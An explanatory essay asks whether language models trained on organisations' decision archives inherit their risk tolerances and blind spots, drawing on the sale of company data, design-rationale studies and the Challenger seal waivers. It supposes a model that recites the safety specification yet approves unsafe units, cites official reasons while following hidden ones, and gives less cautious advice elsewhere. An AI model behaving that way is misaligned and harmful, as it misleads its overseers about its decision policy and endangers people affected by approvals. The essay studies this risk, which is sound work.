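# Do models trained on an institution's decision records inherit its risk tolerances and blind spots?

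## What it means for a model to inherit an institution's judgment

Organizations that design, build or operate things record their decisions in formal approvals, waivers, review comments, tickets, emails and chat. AI developers now train language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, on these records, mostly to teach the models how skilled work gets done. But the records also reflect judgments that nobody wrote down as rules, such as how much risk reviewers would accept and which dangers they never raised. Whether a model learns these judgments along with the work is an open question, and it matters most when an organization then asks the model about its next decision.

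A hypothetical manufacturer of gas compressors requires the relief valve, which vents gas when the pressure climbs too high, to open within half a second. Valves from one supplier take 0.7 seconds. The first time this comes up, the review board writes two pages, asks for monthly inspections and grants a waiver for that one unit. The next few waivers cite the first. By the twentieth, the entry reads "known issue, accept as before", and the board no longer asks for inspections. None of the twenty compressors has had an accident in its first year. The company then trains a model on the archive and asks it to draft the review of the twenty-first compressor, whose valve takes 0.9 seconds.

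The model might recommend approval, because the board approved every slow valve in the training data. It might flag that 0.9 seconds is worse than anything the board has accepted. Or it might apply the specification, which is in the same archive, and reject the unit. The outcome depends partly on how the model was given the archive.

### How records reach a model

A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights. In basic training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words of a text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. Continued pretraining applies this procedure to a new body of raw text, here the compressor company's whole archive, including manuals and chat. The company's model would get a little better at predicting "accept as before" after a description of a slow valve. The procedure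 doesn't distinguish sound approvals from careless ones, since both are text to predict.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specific set of data. A developer might turn the archive into pairs, with the case file as the input and the board's decision as the desired output. This shapes the model's decisions much more strongly, because every example trains it to do what the board did. Whoever chooses the examples could leave out the last ten waivers, or could just as easily leave out the rare rejections because they look atypical.

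In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a grader scores the result, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Developers build simulated workplaces for this, called "reinforcement learning gyms", where an AI agent carries out office tasks among realistic messages and files. An institution's judgment can enter a gym through the material the agent reads while it works and through the grader. If the grader rewards agreement with what the institution did, the agent learns the institution's decision-making habits fairly directly, but the institution's attitude to risk may hardly matter if the grader rewards passing a software test.

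"Inheritance" below means a change in the model itself. Continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can all produce it, but retrieval alone cannot, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant documents at the time of use and adds them to the model's prompt. The model may well follow the precedents in those documents, and an answer based on twenty retrieved waivers could look just like one from a fine-tuned model. But if somebody deletes the waivers, retrieval can no longer influence the answers, while a trained model keeps whatever it learned. Companies can combine retrieval with training.

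### The trade in company archives

Most of this material used to stay inside the company that produced it. In April 2026, SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down, opened a marketplace for it called Asset Hub. According to its launch statement, SimpleClosure offered source code immediately and "workspace data" in a trial version. The marketplace's page, *Turn your startup assets into capital*, lists communications, documents, designs and tickets, and promotes the links between them because they help buyers understand "how work moved from idea to final output".

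Forbes counted nearly 100 SimpleClosure deals over a year, priced from $10,000 to $100,000 each, according to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*. Landymore's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* cites the same Forbes report for a total of over $1 million recovered for founders. If the true total was close to that, the typical deal was near the bottom of the range. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the count had passed 150 by October and that one founder of a failed crypto startup had received about $25,000 for code, with perhaps $15,000 still to come for workspace data.

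Companies still in business get larger offers. According to a November edition of Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), WIRED saw brokers' pitches offering one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, and in one email possibly $2 million. The Chinese business paper 科创板日报 reports in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) that the AI data company Mercor offered the startup Warmly up to $300,000 for its chats, code history, project files and meeting transcripts, eight days after Warmly announced its sale to HubSpot. Warmly's founder turned down this offer and several similar approaches.

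In the largest known deal, Google won the bankruptcy auction for the internal data of Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Google bid $10 million and Mercor bid $7.5 million. Bomey (2026), in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*, lists emails, chats, project management documents, audits and financial databases, and quotes Google as saying that the data can help improve its products and AI models. TechSpot's *Google pays $10 million for 100 million Spirit Airlines emails* (2026) also lists aircraft operations data. Reports disagree on the amount of data. The usual figures are 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages, but SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) cites a November court filing that lists about 1.9 billion emails and 91 million stored files.

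A judge approved the sale on November 17. By then, Google had promised the flight attendants' union that it would leave out health data, drug test results, and employees' safety and disciplinary records, according to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026). These files are about individual workers, so the promise has little bearing on engineering or maintenance approvals. It is unclear from the news reports whether the archive holds any such approvals.

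Buyers mostly want to train agents, so they want records that preserve the disorder of real work. TechSpot, in its account of the Forbes story, describes demand for data that shows how decisions unfold inside organizations. 科创板日报 gives the example of a ticket reporting that an employee cannot log in, a chat thread in which engineers discuss the cause, an email containing the fix, and a code history showing the change. Together, these records can teach an agent how to do the job. Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells a simulated holding company for agents to practice in, told Forbes that accurate testing requires the "noise" of real workplaces. The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending up to $1 billion on reinforcement learning gyms, which are simulated environments for training agents.

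The trade shows that deliberations are entering training on a commercial scale, and that buyers value them because they show people deciding. The usual cleaning removes names, phone numbers and passwords but would leave "known issue, accept as before" untouched. But the sellers are not representative of institutions that manage physical danger. SimpleClosure's *For data asset buyers* mentions roughly 100 participating companies in software, finance, healthcare, entertainment and consumer products. A general model trained on many such archives is also exposed to many different attitudes to risk, and any one company's habits make up a small part of the mixture. The compressor company faces the same risk in a more concentrated form, because it trains a model on its own archive for its own reviews. Landymore also questions whether the practices of companies that went out of business are the best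 preparation for an AI that is supposed to succeed in business.

The supply of workplace records may not last in its present form. Lawmakers in Washington state are pushing a bill that would stop employers from selling even de-identified records. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* that it would also apply to in-house training. Meanwhile, possible buyers keep appearing. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that SpaceX has discussed buying data from defunct startups to train its Grok models.

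### Tolerances, blind spots and drift

Risk tolerance is the level of expected harm up to which an institution will still approve something. A simple rule makes this exact. Let *p* be the probability that a unit fails, *L* the loss if it does, and *B* the benefit of shipping it now. The board approves when

*p* × *L* < *B*.

Suppose that shipping the twenty-first compressor on time is worth $200,000 and that an accident would cost $20 million. The break-even failure probability is 1 in 100, so the unit ships if the probability is 1 in 1,000 (an expected loss of $20,000) but stays in the factory if it is 1 in 20 (an expected loss of $1 million).

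Real boards can be stricter or laxer than this. We can represent the difference with a multiplier *t*, so that a board approves when *p* × *L* < *t* × *B*. A board with *t* = 0.1 approves only if the benefit is more than ten times the expected loss, while one with *t* = 5 accepts expected losses of up to five times the benefit, perhaps because the people who would get hurt have no part in the decision.

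Someone learning from the archive cannot infer *t* from an approval alone. For example, two companies could have the same slow valve and the same stakes. Northern's board believes that the failure probability is 1 in 1,000 and applies the plain rule, *t* = 1. Southern's board believes that it is 3 in 100, an expected loss of $600,000, and approves anyway because its *t* is 5. Both write "known issue, accept". Their decisions differ only on a later product, when both boards know that a laboratory has measured a failure probability of 3 in 100. Northern refuses and Southern approves. The terse entries alone do not contain enough information for a model to distinguish the two boards. A model trained only on Northern's entries could therefore become more tolerant of risk than Northern's board, which had only misjudged how likely the valve was to fail.

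Northern's error is a blind spot, which is a class of hazards or options that an institution systematically fails to consider or misjudges. Often the institution misses the hazard altogether. The full expected harm is a sum over every way that a unit can fail, and a failure that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the board's estimate, however likely it is. For example, a slow relief valve may be harmless by itself but dangerous when a second valve freezes, and a board that has always reviewed one part at a time would miss the combination. Extra caution does not help much, because the board would still be applying even a very small *t* to an estimate that omits the hazard. Options can be missing too. If nobody ever proposed a different supplier, the archive contains no argument against one.

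Normalization of deviance happens when people come to see a departure from a safety norm as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In the compressor archive, each year without an accident lowers the board's estimate of *p* or makes the estimate seem unnecessary. Twenty such years are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If every waived unit had a 1 in 20 chance of an accident in its first year, the company would still see no accidents among twenty units about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20), even though the plain rule would have rejected every one of them at those odds. An archive that spans such a drift contains several standards, which grow more casual over time. A model trained on it without regard to dates could learn the early standard, the late one, or something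 in between.

The written specification still requires half a second. *Theory in Practice* (1974), by the organizational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, distinguishes the "espoused theory" that people give when asked how they would act from the "theory-in-use" that governs what they do. Observers have to infer the theory-in-use from behavior, and the people themselves may not know that the two conflict. An institution's stated policy can likewise differ from the policy it follows. Company archives tend to contain evidence of both, so a model trained on them could recite the specification when a user asks about the rules and still approve the next slow valve. Asking a model what it thinks of waivers therefore shows very little about how it would decide on them. Evaluators have to give it cases and use its decisions to estimate its decision policy, which is the weight it gives to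 each feature of a case.

### Three strengths of inheritance

"The model inherited the board's judgment" can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs.

The weakest claim is *repetition*, meaning that the model decides familiar kinds of cases as the board would have. For example, it approves another compressor with a 0.7-second valve. A shallow association between slow valves and approvals is enough to produce this behavior, which may be all the company wanted for routine work. A developer can test for repetition by withholding some of the board's decisions from training and comparing the model's answers with them.

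A stronger claim is *transfer of tolerance*, which means that the model accepts roughly the same level of expected harm as the board would, even in cases unlike any in the archive. An example is a cracked bracket on a different machine, where the model is given the probability of failure and the resulting loss. A match with the board is weak evidence by itself, because the base model (the model before training on the institution's records) may already have had a similar tolerance. The claim also requires evidence that training moved the model's tolerance closer to the board's.

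*Spillover* means that the attitude turns up in tasks unrelated to the archive. For example, when a user asks whether to skip the backup before moving a database, or whether worn tires will last another winter, the model gives less cautious advice than it did before training. A company that tests its model only on compressor reviews would miss this.

A model need not acquire these in order of strength. Training could make it careless in general while leaving it poor at predicting what the board would say about a given unit. The base model was also trained on plenty of public text about valves, which may have covered the hazard that the board overlooked. The model inherits that blind spot only if training on the archive stops it from raising a hazard it could have raised before.

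No published study appears to have trained a model on an engineering institution's deliberations and then compared its risk tolerance with the institution's own, so there is no direct evidence on whether any of this happens with engineering records. The trade in archives has not produced such evidence either. MIT Technology Review found that no company had released tests comparing training on real company data with the alternatives. Such tests would presumably measure how well agents do their tasks, not how much danger they accept.

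In the missing experiment, researchers would estimate an institution's tolerance from part of its decisions, train a model on the archive, and give the same new cases to the trained model, the base model and the institution's own reviewers. They would also train a second model on the archive of a stricter institution in the same trade, to test whether any shift came from the particular institution or just from training on a lot of engineering paperwork. Estimating tolerance is the hard part, because it requires records of what the reviewers believed about the probability and cost of failure when they signed. Without those records, Northern and Southern look the same.

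## What engineering records capture and leave out

A reader can distinguish a board that tolerates risk from one that has misjudged it only by knowing what the board members believed when they signed. Those beliefs are part of the *design rationale*, the reasons behind a design decision, including the alternatives considered and the arguments for and against them. Researchers have been trying to get designers to record this rationale since about 1970. Their notations and field studies are the best guide to what a company's archive contains, and so to what a model could learn from it directly and what the model would have to infer.

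### One decision in three formats

Suppose the compressor board discusses two options when considering its first waiver, for the 0.7-second valve. It could ship the unit now and inspect the valve every month, or hold the unit until the supplier delivers a faster valve.

Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed the *issue-based information system* in 1970 for debates about planning and policy. It breaks a discussion into issues, positions on each issue, and arguments for and against each position. The issue here is whether to ship the unit with a 0.7-second valve. One position is to ship it with monthly inspections. An engineer supports this with a test in which the pressure stayed below the vessel's limit, and a colleague objects that the valve was warm during the test. The other position is to wait, which would meet the specification but deliver the compressor six weeks late. Horner and Atwood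 (2006) explain in *Design Rationale* that Rittel saw planning as an argument among people who understand the same problem differently. A record in this format therefore keeps the objection about the warm valve even if the board overrules it.

Allan MacLean and colleagues published a sparer notation, *questions, options and criteria*, in 1991. The designer writes down a question, lists the options, and links each option to the criteria that count for or against it. Designers usually draw this as a diagram, but a grid holds the same information:

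| How should we deal with the slow valve? | Pressure stays below the limit | Unit meets the specification | Delivery is on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship now, inspect monthly | + | − | + |
| Wait for a faster valve | + | + | − |

The grid shows that the board gave up the specification to keep the delivery date, but not how large a shortfall it would accept to avoid a given delay. A reader can't tell from plus and minus signs whether the board would also have accepted a 0.9-second valve, or would have waited if the delay had been one week.

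The *architecture decision record* (ADR) is the format that a company archive is most likely to contain, at least if the company writes software. Michael Nygard popularized it in 2011. An ADR is a few short paragraphs under fixed headings, which fit a valve as well as a database:

Suppose an engineering decision record covers a relief valve on Unit 1 that opens in 0.7 seconds, although the specification requires 0.5 seconds. Under context, the record notes that a faster valve would delay delivery by six weeks. The decision, marked as accepted, is to ship the unit with the present valve and inspect it every month. The record lists three consequences: the customer gets the unit on time, the institution takes on twelve inspections a year, and the unit does not meet the specification.

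Nygard's template has no heading for rejected options, although an author can mention them under "Context". A later template, MADR, adds a comparison of the options with their advantages and disadvantages. In *One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026), 33 software engineering students documented one decision with each template. Nygard's scored higher overall on a measure that rewarded speed, few visits to the help pages and willingness to recommend the template, but several students said that MADR explained the reasons more clearly. If working engineers also favor Nygard's template, teams will be more willing to write records that have no section for rejected options.

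None of these formats asks for the probability of failure, and none can hold an option that nobody in the room thought of.

### How often readers find the reasons

The field studies are mostly small, and there are few of them for such an old subject. In *Design rationale*, Burge (2008) surveyed more than thirty years of work and concluded that many rationale projects, perhaps most, had received little or no empirical evaluation.

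Researchers who watched engineers at work found gaps in the documentation. Kuffner and Ullman (1990) studied mechanical engineers who were modifying existing designs. The usual documentation, blueprints with specifications, typically lacked some of the information the engineers were looking for. Garcia, Howard and Stefik (1994), in *Improving Design and Documentation by Using Partially Automated Synthesis*, studied people who design heating and ventilation systems for buildings. Garcia videotaped experienced designers from three companies as they thought aloud. The team then examined how architects, owners' engineers and other designers questioned the results on eight projects.

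These readers frequently wanted to know the reasons for a decision, which the documents often did not contain. Garcia and colleagues give no percentage for "often", but they do count the written questions on four of the projects: 63 requests for clarification, at least seven requests for a justification, and eleven challenges to a choice. Most of the written questions were therefore about what the design was or how it worked, though people can also ask how something works to learn the reasoning behind it. In one exchange, a reviewer had to ask why the designer had chosen 15 air changes an hour when 12 was fairly normal. The designer gave a sound reason, citing a facilities manual and the needs of a laboratory fume hood.

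Documents written to preserve rationale do better, but they still leave many questions unanswered. In 1996, Laurent Karsenty tested such documents with designers who had to reuse an earlier solution to a mechanical engineering problem. *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale* (Sutcliffe and Ryan, 1997) reports that the documents answered 41 percent of the designers' questions, and that the unanswered ones included questions about interfaces and about how the device carried out its functions. Horner and Atwood report the same 41 percent as a share of the questions about rationale alone. That would mean the documents failed to supply more than half of the reasons designers wanted, whereas on Sutcliffe and Ryan's account they could have covered the reasons well and neglected the device. Horner and Atwood's version is more likely, because they also list Karsenty's explanations,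 which include analysts' failure to capture the relevant questions, options or criteria.

A study of Linux seems to show the opposite. In *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel*, Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2024) read 366 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, for the component that shuts down a program when the computer runs out of memory. They found rationale in 98.9 percent of the messages and, on average, in about 60 percent of a message's sentences.

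They had picked this component because they expected good explanations there. Linux asks contributors to explain why they are making a change, and people can disagree about which program to kill. They also defined rationale broadly. A bare "fix" or "cleanup" counted, since it implies that the author thought something was wrong. When the three annotators could not agree on a sentence, it received every label that any of them had given it. The result shows that a community can make engineers give reasons routinely, but it does not measure how good the reasons are. A commit history also contains only the changes that maintainers accepted. Rejected patches survive on the mailing list, if at all, so training a model on the code history alone would leave out most of the refusals.

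By contrast, developers rarely recorded the rationale for a system's architecture in the 2,000 open-source projects that Ding and colleagues surveyed, according to Nogueira and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because a developer can explain a changed line of code in one sentence, in a message they have to write anyway. Explaining a whole system's architecture takes much longer, and the software still works if nobody does it.

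### The reasons engineers give when asked

The reason recorded for a decision may also differ from the reason it was made. In *What rationales drive architectural decisions?*, Borowa, Lewanczyk and colleagues (2023) asked 63 software practitioners to name up to three reasons that most often drove their architectural decisions. Ease of development came first with 23 mentions, followed by maintainability with 15, and performance and prior knowledge with 14 each. Ten people mentioned reliability, five mentioned security, and two said they wanted to add a skill to their résumé.

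In follow-up interviews with 13 of these people, Borowa and colleagues found that beginners preferred what they already knew because they feared failing, while veterans preferred it because they were comfortable. One interviewee described "resume driven development", in which engineers choose technologies that will look good in a job application. The sample leans towards beginners, and more than half of it came from company stalls at a career fair. The answers are also self-reported, so people may have withheld less flattering reasons or been unaware of them. If so, convenience and familiarity matter even more than the counts suggest.

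Familiarity can be a sound reason to choose a tool, since a team that knows a tool also knows how it fails, but the written record may give a different reason. *Proof of Concept as a First-Class Architectural Decision Instrument* (Antognolli and Petrillo, 2026) describes a bank choosing between two tools for managing changes to its databases. Liquibase left the better audit trail and was better at undoing changes, although it lost the latter advantage when developers wrote their changes in plain SQL, the standard database language. The developers preferred Flyway because it was simpler and closer to what they already did, and the final recommendation was to use it. A one-line record that read "Flyway meets compliance requirements" would be true but would omit the developers' preference, which tipped the decision. A model trained on many such records could learn to cite compliance while reproducing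 a preference for convenience.

Interviewees also had different reasons for leaving a concern out. Only three of the 63 people mentioned functional suitability, which is whether the software does what it is supposed to do. Several interviewees thought it was too obviously important to mention. Hardly anyone mentioned portability, which is how easily software moves from one system to another. Interviewees explained that newer technology takes care of it, or that it did not matter for their own projects. If a concern is missing from the records, a reader can't tell from them whether everybody shares it or nobody does.

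### Why reasons go missing

Horner and Atwood divide the omissions into unintentional and intentional ones. They draw on design theory and earlier studies and do not measure how common each kind is, but their account explains much of what the field studies found.

If somebody writes up a decision a week later, people have forgotten some of the discussion, the sketches and remarks that prompted the decision are gone, and sometimes the designers are too. Much of the discussion happens in corridors, where nobody takes minutes. Some of what designers know is tacit, meaning that they use it in their work but cannot put it into words. Some people stay silent when they disagree, to avoid a confrontation, so the minutes of a divided meeting can look unanimous. Horner and Atwood also point out that designers see nothing worth recording in a routine case and are too busy to record their reasoning in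 a crisis.

A notation can lose information, as Sutcliffe and Ryan saw when they taught the questions, options and criteria notation to about twelve software designers at one company. The group had fifteen minutes to work on a safety device for a gas jet, which must not cause explosions. Thirty-one percent of what they said was about the notation rather than the device. They discussed whether a year of software work would be worth doing for a contract of that size, but could not find a way to put this into the diagram, so they settled for low product cost and low development cost as criteria. Their discussion had come close to stating how much effort the safety device deserved, but the criteria contain no amounts. Eight months later, none of the designers who responded had used the notation again, mostly for lack of opportunity, and no manager had asked them to.

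Designers often omit their reasoning intentionally because recording it takes them work and the benefit goes to a stranger years later. Horner and Atwood also describe designers who keep quiet to protect themselves, because someone might use the information against them or second-guess their reasoning. People who work around the official procedure have an obvious motive not to describe how. Companies may also want to hide their reasoning from competitors. Horner and Atwood do not discuss lawsuits, but liability is another plausible motive. After an accident, a memo showing that the board knew about the slow valve would help the injured party's case.

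These deliberate omissions mislead a model more than random forgetting would, because they are selective. Suppose a board granted 100 waivers, half because tests showed that the valve was safe and half because the delivery date was close. Engineers record the test result nine times out of ten, but admit to the delivery date only one time in ten. Of the 100 waivers, 45 cite tests and 5 cite the date, so the date accounts for 10 percent of the stated reasons when the true share is 50 percent. A larger archive written the same way would give the same wrong share. If engineers had instead forgotten to record reasons at random, the share would have stayed close to 50 percent.

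Engineering records are particularly likely to leave out rejected options. For *Requirements for a Design Rationale Capture Tool to Support NASA's Complex Systems*, Hooey and Foyle (2007) interviewed experienced designers from NASA and industry and reviewed designers' log books and emails from past projects. They report that designers rarely document the ideas they evaluated and rejected, even though it is often more informative to know why something was left out. They do not count cases, since their aim was to specify a software tool. One of the tool's requirements, private areas for designers' own ideas, suggests a possible motive. Designers wanted these areas partly because an idea that fails on one project may be useful on another, and they want to keep ownership of it.

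Hooey and Foyle found that the goals behind a design also often go unstated. Their example is a cockpit display meant to let pilots take in the situation at a glance. A designer who doesn't know this goal might add precise steering information. That would keep pilots' eyes on the display and defeat its purpose, but someone checking only the drawings would not see the mistake.

Sometimes a team makes the whole decision outside the record. Software teams often build a quick experiment, a "proof of concept", to find out whether a technology will work. Antognolli and Petrillo describe teams that then adopt the technology without writing an ADR. The experiment has settled the question, but nobody can later say what the team assumed or measured. They call such decisions "made off the record" and the result a "ghost architecture", but don't estimate how common the pattern is. The same thing would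 happen at the compressor company if a mechanic tried the slow valve on a test bench and told the board that it was fine. The archive would record the board's confidence in the valve but not the test behind it.

### Tidied, reconstructed and sufficient records

In their 1986 paper *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It*, David Parnas and Paul Clements argued against recording everything as it happens. They observed that real design never proceeds neatly from requirements to solution, because customers do not know exactly what they want, important facts turn up late, people make mistakes, and designers bring favorite ideas from their last project. Even so, they advised designers to write the documents that an ideal process would have produced, because a later reader wants to understand the system and has little use for a diary of how the team arrived at it. Mathematicians do the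 same when they publish a clean proof and leave out the months of false starts.

"A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It" (Parnas and Clements, 1986) advises designers to write their documentation as if they had followed an ideal process, and to record the alternatives they rejected, with the reasons. This is good advice for human readers, but it makes the archive a misleading sample of how the institution decides. The documents present every conclusion as following from its premises and leave out hesitation, changes of position and time pressure. A model trained on them would learn how the institution justifies its decisions, which may differ from how it makes them. Chat logs include the hesitation and the time pressure, but much of the argument in them makes sense only to people who were there. This is one reason buyers of company data want the tickets, chats and documents together.

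Gruber and Russell (1993), in *Generative Design Rationale*, saw a different problem with notes: their writers cannot foresee what later readers will ask. The compressor board explained why it accepted a slow valve with monthly inspections. Ten years later, a customer wants to run the machine in the Arctic, where no inspector can reach it in winter. However complete the notes were at the time, they don't cover whether the valve is acceptable without those winter inspections. Gruber and Russell therefore doubted that "record and replay" tools, such as electronic notebooks and decision histories, would be adequate. They proposed capturing information during the design and combining it with general knowledge of the field to construct an explanation when somebody asks.

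The heating and ventilation study included a program that worked much like this. It used a model of how the quantities in a design constrain one another to predict each choice, and prompted the designer for a reason only when the prediction was wrong. Garcia and colleagues tried it on a five-story office building with two designers, each with more than ten years' experience. The designers explicitly decided 15 to 20 of the roughly 150 quantities in such a design, left the rest to the program and checked the values at the end. The reported success rate was about 95 percent.

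That figure includes the quantities that the designers had left to the program. Among the choices that the program compared with a designer's own, the published counts show 4 mismatches out of 17 in one session and 6 out of 12 in the other. Two sessions are only suggestive, but the result fits what one would expect. An outsider who knows the trade can reconstruct what nearly every designer would do, and does worse where the individual designer exercises judgment, which is mostly where risk tolerance comes in.

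A deeper limit of reconstruction is that the program could produce a reason that would justify the designer's choice but was not necessarily the designer's own. If both reasons lead to the same choice, agreement on the choice can't show which one the designer had, however often it occurs. Language models can now write such explanations for any decision, but these have the same limit.

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examines what a record must preserve when an open question is given an official status, such as "accepted", so that a later reader does not have to guess. By Brandes's definition, a sufficient record is true and gives later readers enough to work with, even if they can consult nothing else except the material it cites. They must be able to say why the decision got its status, judge how much weight that status can bear, derive it again (or see why that is impossible), and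 challenge it.

Brandes derives ten questions from these uses. What did someone assert, and why was it not already settled? What material did the decision rest on, who decided, and which rule did they apply and how? What status resulted, where does it hold, and for how long? What does the status not establish, and what must stay true for it to hold? Can someone repeat the decision, and where can someone contest it? Brandes notes that the older formats, including the ADR, have no place for several of these answers, such as the rule that settled the matter or the limits of the status.

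The first compressor waiver contains answers to many of these questions, but the twentieth contains little more than a status. The first waiver was reasonable because of the monthly inspections, which the twentieth doesn't mention. Brandes warns that people read "accepted" as "true". The corresponding mistake with a training set of compressor reviews would be to read "accept" as "safe".

A well-formed record can still be false. To test automatic checks, Brandes made 164 variants of three invented records, each with a single defect. The basic check, which looks only at a record's structure, rejected all 51 variants that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. Stricter checks caught more, but Brandes had designed both the defects and the checks, so the catch rate means little. More importantly, a false record can pass every check, because a program that reads only the record has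 nothing to compare it with. In a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, which Brandes cites, some respondents described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. A company that filters its archive for complete and consistent records before training may not reduce the share that are false.

Brandes also applied the ten questions to real decisions from a different field. EU law requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content, and to submit those reasons to a public database. The database's format fully answers four of the questions, partly answers two and leaves four unanswered, including what the status depends on. The free text addressed any of those four in only two of 25 real statements. No comparable test on engineering waivers seems to exist.

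Brandes disagrees with Parnas and Clements about when the record should be written. A sufficient record must state the grounds on which people actually decided, so in practice they have to write it when they decide. A reader cannot distinguish a later account, however accurate, from a rationalization. American courts apply a similar rule to government agencies, judging a decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The tidied document is probably more useful to someone who has to maintain a compressor, but the record written at the time is much better for finding out how much risk the board accepted. A model that learns from the tidied version has no way to recover what the tidying changed.

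A record can also be sufficient even if the decision was wrong. A board that accepts five times the risk it should could still document its decisions very well. Those records would let a reader or a model tell whether a board was risk-tolerant or mistaken, but they would also make the risk tolerance easier to imitate.

### What a model could recover from other traces

An unrecorded reason can still affect what people write down. Garcia and colleagues noticed that heating designers work out how much space the air ducts need without mentioning the air speed they have in mind, which affects how noisy the building will be. But speed equals airflow divided by the duct's cross-section, so anyone who has those two numbers can calculate it. A design that moves 6,000 cubic feet of air a minute through a duct of 4 square feet implies a speed of 1,500 feet a minute. From hundreds of designs, a model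 could learn what speed the firm usually accepts, and roughly how much noise, although no document mentions either.

Risk tolerance could leave the same kind of mark if the files contain the measurements that reviewers responded to, along with cases on both sides of the line. An archive with nothing but approvals shows that the limit lies somewhere beyond the worst approved case and does not show where. Inference also works better for habits than for single events. A cluster of waivers just before each delivery date suggests that the date mattered, but it cannot show that the date decided any one of them. The chances therefore depend on why the information is missing:

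| What is missing | Example from the compressor company | Traces that may remain | Could a model infer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | An experienced reviewer's feel for how slow is too slow | Many decisions on valves with known opening times, including refusals | Often, as a pattern in the decisions. Not if the reviewer relied on something that never reached the file, such as the sound of the valve. |
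| Too obvious to write | The vessel must not burst | Textbooks, standards and other companies' documents | Usually, from general training. The risk is that the model takes silence for indifference. |
| Rejected options | Holding the unit for a faster valve | Drafts, chats, supplier quotes, abandoned drawings | Partly. The option may be recoverable where the discussion survives, the reason for rejecting it less often. Final documents alone may show neither. |
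| Embarrassing reasons | The board approved the valve to meet the delivery date | Dates of approvals, private messages, different treatment of similar cases | Sometimes, as a tendency across many cases. For a single case the model will probably repeat the official reason. |
| Never considered | A slow valve is dangerous when a second valve freezes | None in the archive until something goes wrong; possibly accident reports and research from elsewhere | Not from the archive. The model may know of the hazard from its earlier training, but nothing in the records would prompt it to raise it. |

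## What accident investigations reveal about accepted deviations

After a fatal accident, investigators can obtain memos, minutes and problem reports that an institution would normally keep private. Accident investigations are therefore the one setting where outsiders can compare what an institution wrote about a danger with what happened next.

The best-documented case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced it to a joint in the right booster rocket, where the seals failed to hold back hot gas. By then NASA had been seeing damage to these seals for more than four years and had kept approving flights.

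### How seal damage became acceptable

Each booster came to the launch site in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each "field joint" between segments, the second as a backup for the first, and a layer of putty shielded both from the heat. The nozzle had a similar joint. According to the Commission, neither NASA nor its contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

A test in 1977 showed that pressure opened the joint, although the designers had calculated that it would close. Thiokol did not expect this to cause significant problems. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed, and a memo of January 1979 called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". Investigators found no reply to it. The shuttle began flying in 1981 with the same basic joint, and the findings accumulated:

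| Date | Finding | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas eats 0.053 inches into a primary ring, the deepest erosion ever found in a field joint after a flight | No mention in the top-level review for the next flight |
| 1982 | Tests convince Marshall's managers that the backup ring may not work once pressure opens the joint | NASA reclassifies the joint as having no backup, then waives its own backup requirement in March 1983 |
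| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints on one flight | "Remedial action-none required" |
| January 1985 | At 53°F, the coldest launch so far, gas gets past primary rings and heats a backup ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle never seals and loses 0.171 inches; the backup ring loses 0.032 | A formal launch constraint, which the project manager waives for every later flight |

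In 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory. That left a margin of about 5 percent. A year later, the nozzle ring eroded by almost twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, told the Commission that the maximum applied only if the ring sealed in the first place.

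Several managers testified that even after the March 1983 waiver, they had still expected the backup ring to work except when the parts fitted unusually badly. Neither the waiver nor the official list of critical parts contained this qualification. Some tracking documents also kept the old classification long after NASA had changed it, so the archive was inconsistent about whether the joint had a backup.

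The justifications also became shorter. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol presented its analysis in an 18-page briefing that listed low temperature as a factor. Nine days later, the top-level review received a one-page chart that left out temperature. The chart listed the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" and cited a review from the previous year. NASA had officially ruled out that redundancy in 1982. The chart is a real counterpart of the compressor company's "known issue, accept as before".

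The launch constraint of July 1985 should have stopped flights until engineers had solved the problem or could explain why it would not recur. Mulloy waived it six times in a row, and the Commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any briefing for a flight readiness review. In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in the tracking system, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why he had proposed this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On January 23, 1986, five days before the launch, staff at Marshall marked the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that closing it was a mistake.

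The warnings survive in other documents. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote that the same failure in a field joint could end in "a catastrophe of the highest order". A colleague began his October report with "HELP!" The developer's choice of files would determine what a model learned from this archive. A model would learn from the tracking system that the problem was solved, and from the readiness reviews that the damage was acceptable. If the developer paired case files with final decisions, Boisjoly's memo might appear in the input, but the model would still be trained to output the decision to fly.

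### The night before the launch

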